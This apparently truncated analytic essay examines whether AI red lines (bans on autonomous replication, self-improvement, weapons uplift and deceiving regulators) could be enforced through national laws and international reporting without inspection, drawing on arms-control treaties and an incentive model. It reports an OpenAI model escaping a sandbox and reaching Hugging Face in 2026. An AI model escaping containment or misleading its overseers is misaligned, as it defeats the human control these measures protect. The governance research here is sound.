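# Enforcing AI red lines through national laws and international reports, without inspection

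## What the model is and who proposes it

An AI red line is an agreed ban on an AI behaviour or use considered too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Typical examples are bans on AI systems that copy themselves without human authorisation and on letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. Scientists, campaigners and UN officials have asked governments to agree on such bans internationally. This raises the old arms control problem of how one state can know that another is complying. One demanding solution is inspection, which gives outsiders access to sites, records, staff or AI systems to check what a state has reported. The minimal model is much less demanding because it leaves inspection out. Each state bans the behaviour in its own law, enforces that law on its own territory and reports to an international body. This is about the weakest arrangement that could still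 be called international enforcement.

The model gives states two duties, national implementation and reporting. National implementation means passing and enforcing domestic laws that carry out an international commitment. Reporting means filing declarations and incident reports with a receiving body, which is an international office or committee. A state files declarations on a fixed schedule to cover its laws, facilities and activities. It files an incident report when something happens, such as an AI system acting outside its authorised limits.

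A recent case shows how little this would demand of a government. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a red line had covered such escapes and the United States had joined the agreement, OpenAI would have had to explain the escape to an American regulator. The regulator would have decided whether the company had broken the law, and the US government would have sent an incident report to the receiving body. Officials in Beijing or Brussels could have read that report and asked questions about it, but they could not have sent anyone to read the logs.

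Verification is any process by which states establish whether others comply, and some of it remains possible without inspection. A government can still compare another state's report with press coverage, whistle-blower testimony or its own intelligence. It loses only the right to visit sites, but that may be most of what matters when the software runs inside a guarded data centre.

### Two calls for red lines

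In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for two days at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). FAR.AI, the research organisation whose Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI, described it in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. On the second day they took their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic according to FAR.AI, though as a host it may not be impartial.

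IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five bans. No AI system should copy itself (usually called autonomous replication) or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. None should unduly increase its own power and influence. None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, which specialists call weapons uplift. None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines. The last ban matters for any arrangement that relies on reports, because if an AI system deceives a state's regulator, the state will file a false report in good faith.

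For enforcement, the scientists wanted governments to start registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. National regulators would then adopt globally aligned requirements, and an international audit would determine whether each country's regulations met the global standard. Access to world markets would depend on the result. The text gives the auditors no explicit mandate to test AI models. Civil aviation already has a similar system, in which the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments oversee aviation safety and leaves the oversight of airlines to those governments.

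The second text, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, reached a much wider public. It was launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, and two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage it. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 15 recipients of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The short text urges governments to reach an international agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. It leaves the mechanisms to a list of frequently asked questions, and the organisers warn that the answers may not reflect every signatory's view.

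The organisers propose three layers of enforcement. A treaty would harmonise the rules, so that companies could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. National governments would turn the treaty into domestic law, license advanced AI systems, require safety audits and impose severe penalties. The top layer would be an international technical verification body, modelled on organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would check whether AI systems "from any company or country" respect the red lines. Its checks would therefore go much deeper than the audit in the Beijing statement.

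The minimal model combines common bans, national laws, regulators with some knowledge of the most advanced AI inside their own borders, and a duty to report that substitutes for verification. Apart from the duty to report, this is nearly what remains of the first text without its audit and of the second without its verification body. Neither group offers the model as sufficient. The Global Call's organisers say that any future treaty needs a clear list of prohibitions, robust and auditable verification mechanisms, and an independent body to oversee implementation. The minimal model has the list but lacks the verification mechanisms, and an office that only collects reports would hardly count as oversight.

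The IDAIS scientists came closer to the model six months later, in Venice. In their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they proposed that states first build domestic authorities able to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimal set of measures: registration of models, disclosure, and tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response. The authorities would also agree on incident reporting. The body would set standards for verification, and commit to using them, only "over time". Read on its own, the opening stage closely resembles the minimal model, but the scientists argued for starting with national authorities and reports, not for stopping there. They also wanted independent auditors to examine advanced models before release, with access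 to the developer's staff, systems and records, and they wrote that in the long run states would "need to go further".

### Reasons to stop short of inspection

The most practical reason for leaving out inspection seems to be that inspectors need something to measure, and states have not agreed on what that is. A chemical weapons inspector can send a sample to a laboratory, but there is no agreed procedure for deciding whether an AI system "substantially" increases someone's ability to design a weapon. The IDAIS scientists in Beijing asked for methods to make their red lines testable before any system came close to crossing them, and those in Venice wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for research into verification. The organisers of the Global Call leave the exact definition of each line to future talks between scientists and diplomats. The Athens Roundtable, one of the meetings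 held since the launch, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) warns that the specific red lines do not represent full consensus.

Without agreed tests, outside inspectors would have access but no way to judge compliance. This is a good argument against rushing to set up an inspectorate, but it also weakens the case for the minimal model. National regulators would have the same problem, and two of them might both honestly report compliance while measuring different things.

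Secrecy is a harder obstacle to overcome. An AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves, are stored in a file, so someone with enough access to examine a model thoroughly may also be able to copy a commercial or military asset. American negotiators raised a similar objection in 2001 when they rejected a draft protocol that would have added on-site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. They argued that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The Venice scientists plainly had this problem in mind, since they wanted funding for research into "privacy-preserving and secure" methods of verification. Secrecy is less of an obstacle to auditing regulators, who could open their rule books and enforcement files without handing over any weights.

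Another argument for the model is speed. In the late 1960s Britain proposed separating biological weapons from chemical ones in the disarmament talks, because a ban on biological weapons looked attainable sooner. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, opened for signature in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has them, followed in 1993. A delay of two decades would be very long in AI. The organisers of the Global Call gave governments about fifteen months, and in September 2026 The Next Web noted that the deadline was four months away and that no agreement existed. States can pass laws and exchange reports while they argue about inspectors, and for anyone who expects dangerous systems within a few years, this may be the best reason to accept the minimal model, at least provisionally.

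The last reason is sovereignty. Here the governments concerned have spoken for themselves.

### What governments and UN officials have said about outside checks

The United States has been the most explicit in opposing international control of AI. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, the United States argued that the UN is the wrong venue and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observed in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI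 Governance Reveals* that the United States was alone in pushing back and seemed sceptical even of voluntary compacts.

Kratsios repeated the position in New Delhi in February 2026. AI governance "must be local", Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He did not mention inspection, but he rejected the international layer to which any inspectors would answer. He also said countries should not join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The minimal model requires countries to give up too little sovereignty to count as such a sacrifice, but this leaves it open to the criticism that it is purely symbolic.

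President Trump has taken the same position. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His opposition is hard to reconcile with the claim by the Global Call's organisers that Vice President Vance is among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails. Yet the administration does not object to verification as such. In his General Assembly speech of September 2025, NBC News reported, Trump promised an "AI verification system that everyone can trust" to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. That system would use AI to check for biological weapons, rather than check AI itself.

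The United States has been willing to cooperate with China to some extent, though this cooperation falls well short of either government examining the other's models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to open a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

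President Xi's recent remarks have been warmer towards cooperation. On 19 November he told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). In July, according to The Daily Jagran, he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Such coordination could take place with or without inspectors. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 is also ambiguous about inspection, since it stresses respect for national sovereignty but supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

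Some Chinese scientists and organisations have committed themselves further. The head of Beijing-based Concordia AI said at the 2024 Seoul summit that consensus on international red lines was urgently needed. Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University signed the Global Call, as did the Chinese AI developer Z.ai. None of them speaks for the Chinese government.

EU law already provides for checks from above the national level. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to a model, including its source code. Member states have therefore accepted that officials in Brussels may examine companies on their territory. However, the power covers only providers that put models on the EU market, and it gives the EU no right to inspect anything on behalf of a worldwide agreement. French President Macron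 said that participants in the Paris call for AI safety and security of November 2026 had committed to better "independent, public assessment" of the most advanced models, as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

The clearest demand from a UN official came from Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that countries hosting AI, and those in its supply chains, should "come together around agreed red lines". He added, "We need independent verification", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity UN rights chief warns*. The rest of that sentence is about collaboration on security within the industry, so it may not be the flat rejection of the minimal model that it sounds like. A week later, in a written statement reported in The Tribune's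 *At a watershed moment for AI*, he asked for agreed safety standards across the sector, subject to "internal independent monitoring". His immediate concern seems to be that companies should not assess themselves. A national regulator with real powers might satisfy that, and Türk could consistently accept an agreement that requires independent checks on companies but not on states.

### From declaration to inspection

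International arrangements differ in how much access each state gives the others. A bare declaration of principle gives the least. For example, on 20 November 2026 Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a declaration alone obliges neither side to pass a law or tell the other anything. Arrangements that give the most access let inspectors demand entry to places that a state never declared.

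| Arrangement | What a state owes the others | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of principle | A statement of intent | The Trump–Xi agreement on military AI that AsiaOne reported |
| Treaty ban and national law | Domestic legislation | The Biological Weapons Convention as signed in 1972 |
| Minimal model | Legislation, declarations and incident reports | The same convention with its later annual declarations, in part |
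| Minimal model with review | The same, plus answers to questions about the reports | The reporting system of the Paris Agreement, in part |
| Audit of regulators | Access to the regulator's rules and records | Civil aviation; the Beijing statement of IDAIS |
| Routine inspection | Access to declared sites | The Chemical Weapons Convention; the IAEA |
| Challenge inspection | Access at short notice to undeclared sites | A further right under the Chemical Weapons Convention |

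The ranking measures access, which is related to effectiveness but not the same. States may comply with a bare declaration for decades if none of them wants to do what it forbids, while an inspected ban can fail if one state wants badly enough to break it. How far the minimal model can be trusted therefore depends a good deal on which red lines it covers. Most of the evidence on how well agreements of this strength work comes from two existing treaties.

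The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has nearly 190 parties. They may not develop, produce, acquire or stockpile biological weapons, and each must take the measures needed to enforce the ban on its own territory. The convention has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another can call for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members hold a veto. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures (CBMs), on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. A small office in Geneva now collects them. The organisers of the Global Call cite the convention as proof that rivals could cooperate at the height of the Cold War. That is a fair point about negotiation, but the Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a very large secret weapons programme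 in breach of it. The organisers themselves say that the Chemical Weapons Convention "went further", with a verification body that has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

The Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty (unrelated to the Paris call on AI), uses a system called pledge and review. Each government sets its own climate target every five years and reports on its emissions and progress every two years. Technical experts review the reports, and other governments can ask questions. States are legally required to set a target and report, but not to meet the target, and the committee that deals with failures is not allowed to punish them. An agreement on AI red lines could borrow the reporting and review almost unchanged, but not the self-chosen commitments, because the red lines would no longer be common if each government decided what to ban.

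## Which red lines states would keep without inspection

The red lines have to be common to all parties, so negotiators must first agree on which bans to include. The 1963 nuclear test ban is a precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could not agree on how many on-site inspections a ban on underground tests would need, so they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance.

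States have no reliable way to learn in detail what computations another state is running, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, so satellites and spies are of limited use. If outsiders can see so little, a ban's success will depend mostly on whether governments want to break it.

### The incentive condition

A government that simply weighs costs against benefits will keep a ban as long as

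G < H + p × P

G is what the government gains by crossing the line, H is the harm it expects to do to itself, p is the chance that other states catch it, and P is the penalty if they do. The penalty includes any response they might make, from ending cooperation to restricting trade.

Inspection raises p, but press coverage, whistle-blowers and intelligence would keep it above zero even without inspectors. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai points out that treaty regimes differ greatly in how they learn about compliance.

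Two examples with invented numbers show how much inspection matters for different bans. In the first, a government lets a developer skip safeguards on an AI system that can copy itself. This saves research time, a gain of 10, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the system escapes and does damage of 300 at home, so the expected self-harm is 60. In the second, a government secretly builds a military AI system that helps its own scientists develop weapons. It gains 30, and the expected self-harm from accidents and leaks is only 5. In both examples, the penalty for getting caught is 50, and the chance of getting caught is 60 per cent with inspection and 10 per cent without.

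| | Replication that escapes its developer | Weapons uplift for the state's own military |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from crossing | 10 | 30 |
| Expected cost with inspection | 60 + 30 = 90 | 5 + 30 = 35 |
| Expected cost without inspection | 60 + 5 = 65 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| What the government does with inspection | Keeps the ban | Keeps the ban, narrowly |
| What it does without inspection | Keeps the ban | Crosses the line |

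The government would keep the ban on replication even if it were certain that nobody would find out, because the harm to itself alone would be six times the gain. Without inspection, it would break the ban on the military system unless other states either found another way to raise the chance of detection above 50 per cent or raised the penalty above 250, five times the original.

Detection does not have to be nearly certain to deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country that secretly advances its AI while its rival complies with an agreement on restraint. Under the model's illustrative payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 32 per cent, which corresponds to an average wait of 31 months for a finding. A receiving body with good press coverage and a few whistle-blowers might conceivably achieve that chance of detection.

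However, a government that cheats anyway at that level of detection still succeeds about 68 per cent of the time. In the model, the chance of catching it is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the rate at which findings arrive and w is the length of the window for detection. The figures above imply a window of about a year. Cutting the cheat's chance of success to 10 per cent would take roughly six times the detection rate, or an average wait of about five months for a finding. This is probably the better standard for a ban where one successful breach could be a catastrophe, but national reports alone seem unlikely to meet it. In the model, faster detection can also be so burdensome that states refuse to join, which is a reason for weaker checks.

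### When self-harm is not enough

The case for leaving inspectors out of a replication ban rests on H, the harm that a government would do to itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar case about artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). It argues that an arms race would endanger everyone in it so badly that, once political leaders recognised this, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". The paper is responding to some advocates of a treaty who assume that it would need military enforcement. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, has written that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

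A government acts on the harm it expects, which may be far from the real figure. Suppose officials put the chance of an escape at 1 per cent when it is really 20. They would then expect self-harm of 3 instead of 60, and their total expected loss from crossing without inspection would fall to 8, which is less than the gain of 10. With inspection, the expected loss would be 33, so the government would still comply. Inspection therefore protects other countries when a government misjudges the risk, as well as when it acts in bad faith.

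Some of the people who most fear losing control of AI do not rely on self-interest to prevent it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect superintelligence built in the near term to escape human control by default, and they think human extinction would probably follow. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on this danger, and many experts would put the risk lower. People who hold this view have more reason than most to expect governments to stop voluntarily, yet Barnett and Scher call for an international capacity to monitor AI development and, if necessary, enforce restrictions on it.

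Even if incident reports exposed no cheating, they could help governments judge the danger more accurately. If one government reports that a system nearly escaped, officials elsewhere may raise their estimate of the danger. For bans of this kind, incident reports may be more useful as evidence about the risk than about compliance.

A government may also fully understand the danger and race anyway, because it expects others to cross the red lines. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how defecting first improves a state's chance of winning the AI race but deprives both sides of the safety that the agreement gave them. The agreement survives if the loss of safety outweighs the better chance of winning.

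The replication example shows how this could happen. Suppose the government is sure that its rival will cross the line, and that the rival's system already carries a 20 per cent chance of the same disaster. If the two risks are independent, the government's own crossing raises the total risk by only 16 points, to 36 per cent, so the self-harm falls from 60 to 48. The gain rises from 10 to, say, 60, because the alternative is to lose the race. The penalty drops to zero, because the rival can hardly punish others for a breach it is committing itself. The gain now exceeds the self-harm, so both governments cross a line that neither would have crossed alone.

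*Agreements Have a Clock* describes the same trap. Even when its conditions for deterrence hold, it is still an equilibrium for both sides to advance, meaning that neither can do better by changing course alone. Inspection might help by showing each government that the other is holding back. National reports are supposed to give the same reassurance, but a government that suspects its rival of crossing the line will probably distrust the rival's reports too.

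States will therefore keep a ban on autonomous replication without inspection only if they believe it is dangerous and expect their rivals to believe so too. Meeting these conditions is hard for a new agreement, but much easier than getting a state to give up a weapon it wants.

### Why states break treaties

The incentive condition treats every breach as a decision, but some scholars of international law doubt that most breaches are decisions. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) starts from the assumption that states tend to keep their treaties. Officials have little time to recalculate costs and benefits, so they usually follow the existing rule. Treaties come out of long bargaining and already reflect the parties' interests to some degree. Governments also feel bound by law.

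They acknowledge that this is an assumption, because nobody has found a good way to count compliance. For example, they ask how a statistician would score Iraq, which had invaded Iran and Kuwait but never Turkey, Jordan or Saudi Arabia.

When states fail to comply with a treaty, Chayes and Chayes usually blame ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that big changes take. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half of its members had fully met the requirement to report their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries, which for the most part could not report it without technical help.

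If AI follows this pattern, the minimal model would mostly work, and its failures would look like confusion. An episode from the 1980s, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred the United States from testing components of a space-based missile defence, suggests what form the confusion might take. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each planned test against internal rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously and found that the tests complied, but the rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had ever seen them.

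Without agreed tests, national AI regulators could easily do the same, each honestly applying its own criteria. Reports that disclosed the criteria would reveal these differences, and technical help would give smaller regulators the means to run tests, so both are sensible remedies for honest mistakes.

But Chayes and Chayes accept breaches only if they don't threaten a treaty's basic bargain. They compare treaties to American speed limits, which police enforce loosely enough that the average driver goes perhaps ten miles an hour over. They expect states to be stricter where national security is at stake, though even there the United States tolerated a long list of alleged Soviet violations because none threatened the basic bargain. A ban on autonomous replication leaves much less room for breaches, since a single escape may be what it exists to prevent.

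Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, object that a good compliance record may show very little, because states choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school orchestra that loses three quarters of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. Its performance doesn't show that the lost rehearsals were a waste of money.

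The paper measures how demanding a treaty is by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far the treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, and the heavier the punishment needed to deter it. In the paper's model of a trade agreement, a punishment lasting two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The cheating state must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, whatever its victims lost. This is essentially the incentive condition for a ban that a state can break without harming itself.

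The arms control record partly supports Downs and colleagues. SALT II, the American-Soviet agreement of 1979, let each side's stock of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly as both had planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was more ambitious, and several parties cheated on it. It capped converted aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons, but two American ones were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Neither ambiguity nor a shortage of skilled staff could explain these violations. Downs and colleagues admit that later treaties made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, but they suspect that the decline of the Soviet Union had already changed what Moscow wanted.

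The two camps disagree even about ozone. Chayes and Chayes see it as a case of a weak agreement leading to strong ones. The 1985 convention contained no substantive obligations, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50 per cent cut in the main chemicals, and by 1990 the parties had agreed to phase them out. Downs and colleagues see the protocol as another treaty that was easy to comply with, since most of the cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it.

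If Downs and colleagues are right, states would keep the shallow bans almost perfectly, and the body receiving their reports would publish excellent compliance figures. Bans on things governments want would go wrong in other ways. Negotiators might water them down until they forbade nothing that anyone had planned, or a government might sign and then cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. A ban could also become deeper after states signed it, as the technology improved and crossing the line became more useful. Downs and colleagues saw something like this with nuclear weapons, whose falling relative cost was straining the non-proliferation regime.

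Downs and colleagues have the better argument about which red lines to choose. Chayes and Chayes describe well what goes wrong among states that mean to comply. Their remedies, clearer wording and technical help, would be useful once the list is settled, but they would do little about a government that has decided to cheat. Compliance statistics would not settle the dispute for AI, because both sides expect compliance to be high. Evidence on whether any government had given up a project it was already paying for would be more informative.

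### Governments, companies and criminals

The cases so far assume that the government itself crosses the red line. But private companies own much of the most advanced AI, and when a company or a criminal commits the breach, the government can act as the enforcer. No higher authority can search a government's premises, but the government can demand a company's records, send in officials and impose fines. The minimal model leaves these powers in place, which is the main reason it works better against private violators.

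Governments also have different incentives from companies. A company whose system escapes pays for only part of the damage, and it can go bankrupt if the bill is too large. Other people bear the rest, many of them in the company's own country. After an incident like the one in July 2026, when a model reached Hugging Face, a government has good reason to want the company stopped, whether or not a treaty requires it to act.

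*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a company's side of the calculation for Indian data protection law. Compliance costs the company 100 million rupees a year. A breach risks the maximum fine of 2.5 billion rupees and another billion in lost reputation. With a 15 per cent chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it, not complying has an expected cost of 525 million rupees, so the company complies. It would still comply if the chance were 3 per cent. These numbers are illustrative too, but they suggest that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters most, given that the fines are already large. An AI developer might be harder to deter, because complying with a red line could mean holding back a product worth far more than any fine.

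A government that wants to stop its companies from crossing a red line may still fail. Chayes and Chayes point out that every state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, whereas controlling private pollution takes laws, regulators, scientists and money. Even rich countries sometimes fail to control private companies. Iraq's secret nuclear programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which presumably had both the will and the means to control such exports. These are at least the failures that reports and technical help can reduce.

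Choosing a rule that is easy to check also makes the regulator's job easier. Downs and colleagues describe how an international limit on oil discharges from tankers had little success from 1954 to 1978. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which officials could check in port. Port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. For AI, a regulator might find it easier to check that a developer has installed a working shutdown mechanism than to prove that its system will never copy itself. The Paris call of November 2026 moves slightly in this direction. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers pledged to disclose known risks and plan ways of interrupting their models, although the French communiqué mentioned no timetable or sanctions.

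The distinction no longer holds when a government wants its company to cross the line. The government may be paying for the work through a military contract, or it may not want a national champion to fall behind. Downs and colleagues describe something similar in trade, where political leaders keep penalties low enough that they can break the rules when an important industry demands protection. A government could protect its leading AI developer in the same way and still truthfully report that its law was in force.

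### Sorting the candidates

InfoCom's *Παγκόσμια συμμαχία απαιτεί δεσμευτικά όρια για την αποτροπή κινδύνων από την ΤΝ* (2025) lists the Global Call's example red lines, which range from AI control of nuclear launches to systems that impersonate humans. Some cover both government and private acts, and it may be worth separating the two before deciding what an agreement without inspectors should include.

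The clearest example is the red line against weapons uplift. A government may well want AI to help its own scientists build weapons, but it has strong reason to keep that help from terrorists, who might attack its cities. In a related comparison of scenarios, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low if the US government takes over AI development in a race for dominance, and high if private companies carry on with little regulation. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both.

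Self-improvement should also be treated separately from replication. The Beijing scientists and the Global Call put them in one ban, but countries have far more to gain from self-improvement. AI that improves itself without human approval could give a country a decisive lead, whereas a system that has escaped its developer is not much use to anyone. A ban on self-improvement is therefore much less likely to hold without inspection.

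States may not keep a principle they have already accepted. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have endorsed a principle against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but it is not binding. A government that watches its own citizens gains power and does little harm to other states, so they have little reason to punish it. The United States and China have a stronger reason to keep their understanding that humans should control nuclear launches, because a government that handed the decision to software would risk destroying itself by accident.

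AI weapons are a poor fit for red lines without inspection, but inspecting them may not be realistic either. States cannot verify rules on data-centre computations today, though Harack and colleagues estimate that they could after about five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. An agreement reached soon would probably do better to leave such weapons out than to include them on trust, just as the negotiators of 1963 left out underground tests.

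The ratings below are judgements based on the incentive condition, and any of them could change if the technology or governments' fears shift.

| Red line | Most likely violator | Main incentive for the state | Fit without inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication that escapes its developer | Companies | Large self-harm, little gain | Good |
| Weapons uplift for private groups | Companies and criminals | The state is a likely target | Good |
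| Uncontrolled release of harmful cyber agents | Companies and criminals | Its own infrastructure is exposed | Good |
| AI posing as a human without disclosure | Companies | Little to gain by allowing it | Good, but the stakes are lower |
| AI control of nuclear launches | Governments | Large self-harm, but fear of a surprise attack | Fair |
| Self-improvement without human approval | Companies and governments | Large self-harm, but perhaps a decisive lead | Doubtful |
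| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Governments | More power at home, little penalty from abroad | Poor |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Governments | Military advantage | Poor |
| Weapons uplift for the state's own military | Governments | Military advantage, easy to hide | Poor |

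## Writing the red lines into national law

The red lines states would most likely keep without inspection are mainly bans on what companies and criminals do. A treaty binds only governments, so each government must turn these bans into laws its own police and courts can enforce. Dutch courts can apply some treaty provisions directly, while in Britain a treaty doesn't change domestic law until Parliament legislates. In both countries, a prosecutor still needs a statute that defines the offence and sets the sentence.

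The ban on biological weapons has relied on national governments for half a century, but governments have not agreed to take the same approach to AI. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, it is undecided whether such a convention would give an international body enforcement powers or leave implementation to national governments.

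### What Article IV and Resolution 1540 require

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" what the convention bans, both on its territory and in anything under its jurisdiction or control elsewhere. A state that outlaws germ weapons but lets anyone order anthrax by post has met only the duty to prohibit. But Article IV doesn't specify which offences, penalties or regulators a state must create, or by when.

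The convention set no deadline for passing national laws, and states took years to do so. The United States ratified it in 1975, but Congress did not pass a criminal statute to implement it until 1990. China joined in November 1984. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, cites no implementing law earlier than a criminal law amendment of December 2001, which punishes the "illegal" manufacture, trade, transport, storage or release of toxic substances and pathogens. The word "illegal" leaves open what the state itself may authorise. A biosecurity law that expressly prohibits developing or possessing biological weapons took effect in April 2021, more than 36 years after China joined. Older laws may well have covered some of the same conduct, but these delays weaken the argument that the minimal model is quick.

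UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is more specific. The Council adopted it in April 2004, soon after investigators exposed the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It binds every UN member, including those that never joined the weapons treaties. States must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing. States must also control the materials themselves through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export licences.

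Resolution 1540 requires laws aimed at smugglers, terrorists and companies, but it does not require a state to outlaw its own weapons programme. Article IV, by contrast, covers whatever is under the state's control, including government laboratories. An AI measure modelled on Resolution 1540 would suit the ban on weapons uplift for private groups, but it would not restrict a defence ministry that wanted the same help.

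A Security Council committee keeps track of the laws. For each state, its experts fill in a table, called a matrix, that lists the resolution's obligations. It records whether the state has a relevant law and whether that law carries penalties, with separate entries for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The experts work from the state's reports and published official documents, and they visit a country only when it invites them. This system is very close to the minimal model.

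First reports were due in October 2004, and by the Committee's 2022 review about 185 of the 193 UN members had sent at least one. The Committee credited fewer states with legislation against proliferation, about 140 in 2011, up from about 65 in 2006. That count is now fifteen years old, and even a current one would reveal little about enforcement, because an entry in the matrix mainly shows that a law exists. The Committee warns that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance.

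An office in Geneva or New York could keep a similar matrix for AI red lines cheaply, since most states publish their statutes. The matrix would quickly show which governments had passed no laws on the red lines.

### What an AI statute would need

The rows of such a matrix would be the parts of a working statute. The statute has to define a prohibited act, specify who is responsible for it, and set a threshold or test that determines which systems it covers. It also has to require the responsible person to report to a national authority, give that authority powers to investigate, and set penalties, and it has to state whether these rules apply to the government and the armed forces.

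Copying the treaty's wording is a poor way to define the prohibited act. Congress largely copied the wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention into a statute, and federal prosecutors then used it against a Pennsylvania woman who had spread chemicals on a romantic rival's door, car and mailbox, causing a minor burn on the rival's thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover such a crime. The AI red lines are much vaguer than the chemical weapons ban, and no court could sensibly convict anyone under a statute that simply forbade AI systems to "unduly" increase their power.

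Finding someone to hold responsible is harder for AI than for germ weapons, because an AI system that crosses a red line cannot be a defendant. The statute can instead place liability on the developer that trained the system, the operator that runs it, or the owner of the computers it runs on. When OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026, the developer and the operator were the same company. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the operator may be someone in another country whom the developer doesn't know.

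National regulators' powers of investigation probably matter most for this kind of agreement. The international body that receives their reports cannot inspect, so everything it learns officially depends on what the regulators can find out. If a regulator can only read what companies send it, the international body gets only the companies' own accounts, secondhand. Each regulator therefore needs the right to inspect companies within its own country by demanding logs, questioning staff and running its own tests, as well as the right to order a system to stop.

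### A clause against self-copying

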